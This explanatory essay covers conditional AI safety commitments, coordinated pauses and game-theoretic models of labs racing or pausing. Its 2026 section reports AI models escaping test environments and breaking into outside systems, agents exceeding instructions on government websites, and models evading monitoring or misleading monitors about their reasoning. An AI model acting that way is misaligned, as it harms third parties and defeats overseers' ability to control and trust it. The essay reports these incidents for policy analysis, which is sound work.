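# Shared evidence about alignment difficulty as a trigger for coordinated commitments

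## What is a conditional safety commitment, and what sets it off?

A conditional safety commitment is a promise to take a particular protective step if a particular thing happens. In AI policy, most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The step may be tighter security, a limit on who can use a model, or a conditional pause, which halts training or release only once the condition is met. Governments could make such commitments too.

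Conditional commitments appeal to people who cannot agree about the danger. Some researchers expect AI systems to be capable of catastrophic harm within a few years, while others think this is decades away, if it ever happens, and neither group is likely to persuade the other soon. They may still agree on what they would do if somebody showed them the danger. Similarly, a householder who is sure the river will never rise can agree to carry the furniture upstairs if the water passes a mark on the bridge. The householder expects to give up almost nothing by signing, and a more nervous neighbour gets a plan.

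*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Karnofsky is not disinterested, being married to the president of the developer Anthropic and having a financial stake in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

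### A worked example

Karnofsky's main example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "tripwire", Karnofsky's word for the capability that sets off the commitment, is the ability to coach a malicious person to the point of having a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the footnotes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent.

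A developer whose model has this ability may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. People can sign this commitment whether they think the capability is a year away and expect to need costly safeguards soon, or think it is a fantasy and expect to do little beyond some testing.

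A conditional safety commitment has four parts, and each can fail while the others hold. The first is the condition, the state of affairs that matters, which here is a model being able to coach a novice. The second is the evidence that counts as showing the condition holds. Together, the condition and the evidence make up the trigger. The third part is someone to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the fourth is the promised response.

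Most of the technical difficulty lies in getting evidence of whether a model has a dangerous ability. The ideal test would give talented novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists substitutes: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, and, cheapest of all, written questions about chemistry and biology. Most tests in 2024 were of this last kind. A model that cannot answer the questions can hardly coach a novice, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score doesn't show whether the model could help someone build the weapon. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant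 tests that anyone could run in practice, and argues that when a model passes them, developers should assume that it may well have the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

Karnofsky says less about who should judge whether a commitment has been triggered. He mainly suggests company boards and outside auditors, and hopes that regulation will follow. He also suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. A company could then conclude that the danger is real and still decline to act because of what a rival is doing.

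### One company, several companies, states

Most existing commitments are ones that companies make individually. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which safeguards its models must have once they reach certain capabilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which describes if-then commitments as a key part of them. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

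Many of these frameworks originated at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen developers, later twenty, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which, taken literally, is a conditional pause. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published any framework.

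The clearest case of a company acting on such a policy is OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in a risk area. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. In August the company had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models meant for release. The largest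 planned run stayed on hold for longer. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.

So a company will sometimes stop when its own warning condition is met. It is harder to tell how much the written policy contributed, because the incident and the threshold came at the same time. OpenAI also controlled all four parts of the commitment, since it wrote the condition, ran the tests, judged the results and chose the response.

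That arrangement is normal, and the wording of most frameworks gives companies a lot of discretion within it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. Most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps such as pausing, and often leave unclear who has the final decision. The scores measure only what companies have put in writing, and companies may do more than that, but a rival trying to predict a company's behaviour has little else to go on. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts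 as a violation.

The next scale up is a pause that several developers observe together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme of five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and holds back related research.
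3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause the developer of the failed model contains it, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step is what distinguishes this from a company framework, because a test result at one company stops work at another. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of arranging this. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a collective agreement, or all hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any one of them fails. A legislature might also require them to pause. Competitors who agree among themselves to withhold products risk breaking antitrust law, and having an auditor pass on the news of a failure could reduce that risk. However, Alaga and Schuett don't specify the most important number,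 the threshold for a pause. They want it high enough that pauses are rare and low enough that no dangerous model goes undetected, and say that how to strike this balance is an open question.

Three years later, the number is still unspecified. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on November 30, proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no one pass a limit until safeguards are proven adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Of the four parts, the proposal has a response and part of a condition, but no judge.

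An agreement among states would need the same parts, but they would be harder to settle. Under one proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, governments would halt training that their own safety institutes judged dangerous. There is broad interest in at least the groundwork for such an agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group largely from Chinese companies and institutes with some European and other members, calls for capability thresholds set in advance and for safety evaluations whose results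 other countries can compare and review. Its survey of readiness in 24 countries finds that fewer than 30 percent have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Most of these governments therefore could not yet be sure of learning about the evidence that would trigger a treaty's commitments.

All these schemes differ from a call to slow down now, such as the one Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on the ground that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with capabilities. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates the ability to track how risky AI development is ("risk evaluation") from the ability to hold development back ("capability restraint"). A conditional commitment ties restraint to the results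 of evaluation, so it is only as useful as the evaluation is.

### What it would mean for alignment to be hard

Besides what models can do, a separate worry is whether they will do what their developers intend. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is, technically, to make very capable AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Nobody knows how hard this is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios.

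In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are largely sufficient. Anthropic's examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, its own method, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. Misuse and economic upheaval would remain risks, but advanced AI would be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe because safety methods failed. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, AI safety is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control, or dictate values to, a system broadly more capable than they are, and so they must not build one.

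Anthropic also said what it would do in each case. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, its role would be to show that safety methods cannot prevent disaster and "to sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" case, the effort might go into safety research while AI progress was halted. This has the outline of a conditional commitment, with alignment difficulty as the condition, but the document gives no test for telling the scenarios apart and no threshold for how much evidence would be enough.

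Anthropic explains the gap by arguing that the most pessimistic worlds may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot. It concludes that it should always act as though it may be in a bad scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it is not. In the same document, Anthropic says that compelling evidence of danger will probably come only from work on large models. If that is right, employees of the companies that would have to stop will be the first to see the evidence.

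### Why triggers name capabilities

Almost no existing trigger mentions alignment. The six candidate tripwires in Karnofsky's second paper are all capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, one concerns mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate follow the same pattern, with a few exceptions. Google DeepMind lists misalignment among the risks it covers, and xAI and the Korean company Naver list loss of control. But Google DeepMind's framework is still based on capability levels, and xAI's thresholds are scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities.

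The explanation is partly logical. A tester can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do the thing once, but showing that a model is aligned requires predicting its behaviour in untested situations, including those in which it has reason to conclude that nobody is watching. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. The problem has grown since then. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model performed better than earlier ones and was also better at avoiding monitoring.

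Bad behaviour in a test is more informative, but it is also not enough to show that alignment is difficult. One misbehaving model shows that one training run went wrong, and its developer may well be able to fix the problem by retraining. Saying that alignment is hard means that retraining and all other existing methods will keep failing as models become more capable, and no single incident establishes that.

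Alignment does appear in these schemes, but as a required safeguard rather than a trigger. Karnofsky counts "assurance against rogue AI", meaning a sound plan for preventing or catching a model that seeks power against its developers' wishes, among the safeguards that a tripwire might call for. On this reading, a developer whose model can automate AI research must produce the assurance or wait. If alignment turns out to be very hard, nobody will be able to produce it, and developers would have to pause even if nobody had proved that alignment is hard. This depends on companies holding themselves to a strict standard for a safeguard that does not yet exist. Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" in the frameworks they read, where companies mostly describe open research questions.

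During 2026 OpenAI made the standard somewhat more explicit. Its August statement says that the largest training run will wait while the company gathers more evidence of alignment, and that its approach has to extend beyond the existing framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, went further, proposing that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation, including investigations of misalignment incidents, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to Constantin, the first limit in the November proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring is different from alignment, but much more closely related to it than a model's score on a biology test. None of these texts specifies how much evidence would be enough. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) likewise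 makes safety depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". A trigger would have to define what counts as wrong and who makes that judgment.

### Private evidence, shared evidence, common knowledge

Three terms describe who has the evidence and who can check it. Suppose three households share a well and have agreed to stop using it if the water proves unsafe. One household sends a sample to a laboratory and gets back a bad result. This is private evidence for now, because the other households have not seen it or cannot check it.

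The household then posts a copy of the laboratory's report separately to each of the other two. Both read it, ring the laboratory and are convinced. The three now have shared evidence, meaning evidence that every party has seen and accepts. But neither the second household nor the third knows whether the other has opened its post.

Finally, the three households meet in a kitchen, where someone from the laboratory reads the result aloud and answers questions until nobody has doubts. Nobody learns anything new about the water, but the result is now common knowledge, which means that each household knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that it knows, and so on without end.

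OpenAI's August statement was public, so every rival could read that the company had paused and could assume that the others had read it too. This made it common knowledge that OpenAI had been worried enough to stop for two weeks. The statement left out the test results that led the company to suspect Astra had reached the Critical level, and those results stayed private.

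## Why does evidence that convinces one lab change so little?

Two AI labs, A and B, must each decide whether to race towards more capable models or pause. The numbers here are invented, and only their order and rough proportions matter. A lab that races while the other pauses wins the whole market, worth 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 50 to each. If both pause, each gets 40, a little less than 50 because the profits come later. A lab that pauses alone gets 0. But if either lab races, a catastrophe happens with probability p and leaves both with 0.

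The expected value of racing is the prize multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Pausing together carries no risk, so it is always worth 40.

| | No catastrophe | p = 10% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50 each | 45 each | 15 each |
| One races, the other pauses | 100 and 0 | 90 and 0 | 30 and 0 |
| Both pause | 40 each | 40 each | 40 each |

At 10 percent, A should race whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 90 by racing and 40 by pausing. If B races, A gets 45 by racing and 0 by pausing. B's position is the same, so both race. Neither has cause for regret, since each gets 45, more than the 40 each would get if both paused.

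Now suppose the risk is 70 percent and both labs know it. Racing against a lab that pauses brings only 30, so a lab that expects the other to pause does better by pausing too. Against a lab that races, racing brings 15 and pausing brings 0. Each lab's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do, which makes this a coordination game. The labs could end up either racing together or pausing together, and pausing together is worth 25 more to each.

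Finally, suppose that only A learns that the risk is 70 percent. B hasn't seen A's results and still puts the risk at 10 percent, so it races whatever A does. A knows this, and races too, because it gets 15 by racing and 0 by not racing. Both labs would have done the same if A had learned nothing. If both had accepted the evidence, it could have been worth 25 to each of them.

More evidence of the same kind would not change A's decision. While B races, A faces the same danger whether it races or pauses. Its expected payoff is 50 × (1 − p) if it races and 0 if it pauses, so racing is better whether p is 30, 70 or 99 percent. A's decision could change only if A expected B to act differently. This assumes that a lab cares only about its own profits and that it cannot reduce the danger by pausing alone, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

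### Three ranges of risk

If both labs race, each gets 50 × (1 − p), which equals the 40 each would get from a joint pause when p is 20 percent. A lab that races while the other pauses gets 100 × (1 − p), which equals 40 when p is 60 percent. The effect of evidence therefore depends on whether it puts the risk below 20 percent, between 20 and 60 percent, or above 60 percent.

Below 20 percent, racing is best for both labs together, and there is nothing for them to coordinate. (The public may disagree, since it would suffer the catastrophe and doesn't get the 100.)

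When the risk is between 20 and 60 percent, both labs would gain from a pause, but each would gain even more by breaking it. At 40 percent, each lab can expect 30 if both race, 40 if both pause, and 60 if it secretly races while the other pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and agreeing about the evidence does not resolve it. The labs also need a penalty for cheating that exceeds the gain from it. If the risk is p, the penalty has to exceed 60 − 100p, which is 30 at 30 percent risk, 20 at 40 percent and 10 at 50 percent. Stronger evidence, once both labs accept it, therefore lowers the penalty needed to enforce a pause.

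Above 60 percent, no penalty is necessary because neither lab wants to race if the other is pausing. Assurance that the other will pause is enough, though how sure each lab has to be is a separate question.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models two firms developing a technology that might destroy them both. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

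Their model also includes time, which the two-lab example leaves out. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, then past a certain level of technology it is safe to stop, because the rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, each can keep racing forever because the other does, and disaster is then certain. Firms that find out fairly quickly do stop eventually, but each would prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

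A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets the firms pause and start again. It compares the leading firm's capabilities with a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research progresses. The further the leader gets above the threshold, the greater the danger to both firms. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint is stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. This is more hopeful than the two-lab example, in which joint racing can sustain itself however high the risk. One difference is that only the leader's capabilities create danger in this model, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer until the other catches up.

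The later paper also describes how firms could enforce a pause without a government. The expectation that a rival would resume racing can be enough to deter a firm from breaking the pause, but only if the rival would notice. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This is a realistic worry, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

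### Knowing about rivals and knowing about danger

An older model seems to show that sharing information makes things worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

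The risk of disaster depends heavily on what the teams know about their capabilities. One example has two teams, with μ = 2 and e = 1, which means each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the paper's formulas give a risk of 33 percent. If each knows both, the risk is 42 percent, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

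Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get a less gloomy result by changing one assumption. In their model, research involves luck, so the better team doesn't always win. They call a race "decisive" to the extent that a small lead settles it. When states can see each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are nearly level and abandon caution. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so openness is usually safer than secrecy. One of their historical examples is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

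Neither model contradicts the two-lab example, because the labs in the example disagree about the danger. In both models, everyone agrees on how dangerous a given level of safety would be, and the secret is how capable each side is. So Armstrong and colleagues give no reason to keep evidence of danger secret, although they give labs a reason to be careful about revealing their progress.

In practice, it is difficult for a lab to reveal that a model may be dangerous without also revealing how capable it is. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In the same announcement, it told rivals that Astra had made "significant advancements" in coding and cybersecurity. This might have led a competitor that took the danger seriously to slow down, but it would mainly have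 given any other competitor a reason to hurry.

### Why a rival discounts the warning

Telling B what it knows would do little to solve A's problem, because A could also gain from a false alarm. If the real risk is 10 percent and both labs race, each expects 45. If A frightens B into pausing and then races alone, A expects 90. B knows that A therefore has a reason to say the risk is 70 percent whether or not it is, so B learns little from hearing A say it.

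This suspicion is common in the debate about slowing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government action to slow AI have warned that it could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. A company can be sincere and still benefit from rules that hold its competitors back, and outsiders cannot easily tell sincerity from self-interest when both would lead the company to say the same thing.

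Showing B the data would be more persuasive, but A has reasons not to. Test results may reveal how A trains its models and how far ahead it is, and detailed results about hacking or weapons could help people misuse a model. An honest lab and a bluffing lab may therefore publish the same warning without supporting data.

B might also fully believe A's warning and still race. If A's model deceives its testers, B can conclude that A trained it badly and that B's own methods are better. The labs would then disagree about whether the evidence applies to B's models, and seeing A's files would not settle that.

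### Promises with a way out

If a lab kept a promise to pause at 70 percent while its rival raced, it would give up 15 and prevent nothing. The people who designed the first commitments saw this problem. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warns that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones go as fast as they can. It suggests a clause that would let a developer continue if it believed the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high, and if it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

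METR set conditions for using the clause. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to say that the danger was immediate, and keep pressing for limits on every developer, including itself. This admission would be much more credible than an ordinary warning, because a company gains little by declaring its own product dangerous. Even a lab that kept racing would have made some of its private evidence public.

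OpenAI's 2025 version, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew particular criticism. METR's clause depends on a lab's judgment that its rivals have become dangerous and that it has tried everything else, whereas OpenAI's takes effect when a rival releases such a system.

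Anthropic went further in 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the redesign, explains why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but many readers thought the company had committed to pausing alone, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years its models would be capable enough to need protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much, and he did not think this would be a good idea for Anthropic.

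Karnofsky might think otherwise if he could be sure that the rest of the industry would do the same, but he finds that implausible and says he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. This is an objection to the upper range of the two-lab example. Both labs might be better off pausing at 70 percent, but that is little use unless some realistic process gets them to accept the figure and trust each other. Even allowing for his stake in Anthropic, Karnofsky's argument matches A's calculation when A alone has the evidence, and the example does not answer it.

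Release clauses have a drawback of their own. If two labs each promise to pause unless the other races, they can both pause or both race without breaking their word. A rival therefore learns less from such a promise about what the lab will actually do, which is what the rival most needs to know.

### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 are a rough test of this, because several labs obtained alarming evidence within a few months. In July OpenAI said that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though somebody had given them internet access by mistake. Meta disclosed in early August that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls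 on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website.

These incidents gave each lab evidence about its own models, and all three labs disclosed some of what happened. OpenAI also had test results on Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

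OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause over safety. OpenAI said the measures involved great expense and delayed frontier research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. Many Astra workloads stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

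Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a 186-page report a few days before OpenAI announced its pause, and said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. After the announcement, Anthropic still maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. It could accept that OpenAI had a problem and still deny having the same one. Both companies limited or slowed some releases, but neither stopped development altogether.

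In late September OpenAI paused again. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), it halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again in future. OpenAI alone decides when it has met this condition for restarting.

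OpenAI also had more direct signs of alignment trouble. Axios reported in August that Altman had told newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A rival could take this to mean that alignment was getting harder for everyone, or that OpenAI's training methods were at fault.

The most alarming claims were also the hardest to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed,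 while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company addressed the test results. The article's sources were anonymous, and they described models that outsiders could not use. A lab reading the article could learn that people at its competitor were frightened, but it could not judge whether their fear was justified.

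Outsiders could check the labs' progress much more easily than the evidence of danger. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mathematicians could read those proofs, so each lab could see how capable its rival's unreleased models were, but not the evidence that they were dangerous. In the race models, a lab is tempted to cut corners when it knows a close rival is making progress, and evidence that might have counteracted that temptation stayed private.

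Outsiders can sometimes find evidence when a model's behaviour reaches somebody else's computers. The victim of the Hugging Face incident had its own records. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when KQED published its report. Outsiders are much less likely to find evidence when a model deceives its testers inside the lab. The US government had a voluntary review process, but as of August nobody had published its details.

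### When one lab's evidence can matter

OpenAI paused even though its chief rival did not, contrary to the simple version of the example. This may be partly because the pause was short and covered only some of its work. OpenAI also had reasons to pause apart from any effect on rivals. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost even more researchers.

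A's pause may also have reduced the total danger. In the example, one racer is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that each racing lab has an independent 45 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. The risk is then about 70 percent if both race and 45 percent if A pauses. This makes no difference to a lab that counts only its profits, because a lone pauser gets 0 either way. But suppose A also cares about the people who would be harmed, and counts a catastrophe as −100. Racing is then worth 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 50, or −55, and pausing alone is worth −45, so A should pause on its own evidence, whatever B believes.

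The security incidents of 2026 resemble this second case. One lab's models broke into one company's systems, and better containment at that lab would have reduced the danger whatever its rivals did. But if alignment is hard, anyone who built a sufficiently capable model would face the same difficulty. If the risk stays at 70 percent after A drops out, pausing is worth −70 to A, and even a lab that cares about the victims does better by racing. So private evidence does least to persuade a lab to pause when it concerns a danger that any one lab could bring on everybody.

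A long lead helps too. If A is two years ahead, it can pause for six months and still be first. Fudenberg and Koh describe a restrained equilibrium in which the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the follower keeps racing. Karnofsky likewise thinks a few developers far ahead of everyone else might slow AI development somewhat. Probably neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had such a lead in late 2026, when both were producing major mathematical results with unreleased models.

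Alternatively, A may be able to persuade B by pausing when a warning alone would fail. If the risk is 10 percent, A gains from a false warning because it can keep racing while B stops. It gains nothing from a false warning if it also has to pause where B can see it, because its return is then at most 40, less than the 45 from racing together. If the risk is 70 percent, a visible pause that persuades B to join raises A's return from 15 to 40. A visible pause is therefore evidence to B that A believes its own warning.

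How much evidence a pause provides depends on how much the lab gives up and what else might explain the pause. Two weeks is a small sacrifice, and in August both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a rival could attribute the pause to public relations. Karnofsky also expects a long period in which a lab can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He thinks a lab pausing alone in that period would mostly seem to be "crying wolf", though he allows that pausing to sound the alarm might one day be the best option.

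Support for slowing down grew after August. In September Amodei called for it publicly, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. OpenAI later proposed that developers agree on shared limits. But this doesn't show that the August pause persuaded anyone, since the other labs had had incidents of their own and everyone's models were improving quickly. Amodei believes that good practice spreads through recruitment. He writes that when people turn down other companies because Anthropic does something responsible, those companies become interested in doing it too. That may work for a better testing procedure, but a company that stopped developing frontier models would find it harder to attract the people who want to build them. Amodei also says the effect is weaker for a company that isn't in the lead.

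In the same essay, from November, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Read literally, this is a promise to act on private evidence, whatever rivals do. But it applies only if safety is impossible, which is when Anthropic would lose least by stopping. In the two-lab example, racing against a racing rival is worth 15 at a risk of 70 percent, 2.5 at 95 percent and nothing at 100 percent, so a lab certain of catastrophe would lose nothing by stopping. The promise does not cover a lab that thinks the risk is 70 percent and still hopes to solve the problem in time. Amodei also doesn't say what evidence would change Anthropic's view or who would judge whether it had, so a competitor could not tell how close the company was to stopping.

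## What does common knowledge add to evidence that everyone has seen?

Suppose lab A convinces lab B. Both now accept that the risk is 70 percent, and both would rather pause together than race together. But a lab that pauses alone still gets nothing, and neither knows what the other will do.

Let q be the probability A assigns to B pausing. If A pauses, it gets 40 if B pauses and 0 if B races, so it expects 40q. If A races, it gets 30 if B pauses and 15 if B races, so it expects 30q + 15(1 − q), or 15 + 15q. Pausing is better only when q is above 0.6. If A thinks B is 50 percent likely to pause, it expects 20 from pausing and 22.5 from racing, so it races. B does the same calculation and races too. Both labs believe the evidence, but neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

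The confidence a lab needs depends on how bad the evidence is:

| Risk if anyone races | How likely the other lab must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 65% | 78% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 45% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 14% |

The confidence a lab needs before pausing also depends on how quickly it can react. Suppose a lab that pauses alone soon notices and resumes racing, so that it ends up with 10 and its rival with 20, instead of 0 and 30. At a risk of 70 percent, the confidence it needs then falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. A release clause makes a promise to pause less informative, but it also makes the promise safer to give.

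### Expectations about expectations

A cannot become 60 percent confident that B will pause just by knowing that B has read the evidence. B will pause only if B is at least 60 percent confident that A will pause too, so A has to consider what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on. The economist Thomas Schelling described this regress in 1960 with the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store and each try to go where the other will expect them to go.

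The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). For Lewis, common knowledge starts from something public, such as an announcement in a room. Everyone present has reason to believe that it happened and that everyone else has reason to believe so too. From this, anyone can derive as many further beliefs about what others believe as they need, without working through an endless list.

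Robert Aumann, a mathematician, gave a separate definition in 1976. It links two possible situations if at least one of the people cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that a chain of these links connects to the actual one. This test is strict, because a fact fails if it is false in even one far-fetched situation at the end of a long chain.

Aumann also proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be the same. If one lab keeps publicly putting the risk at 70 percent and another at 10 percent, either they started from different probabilities or they don't fully trust each other's figures.

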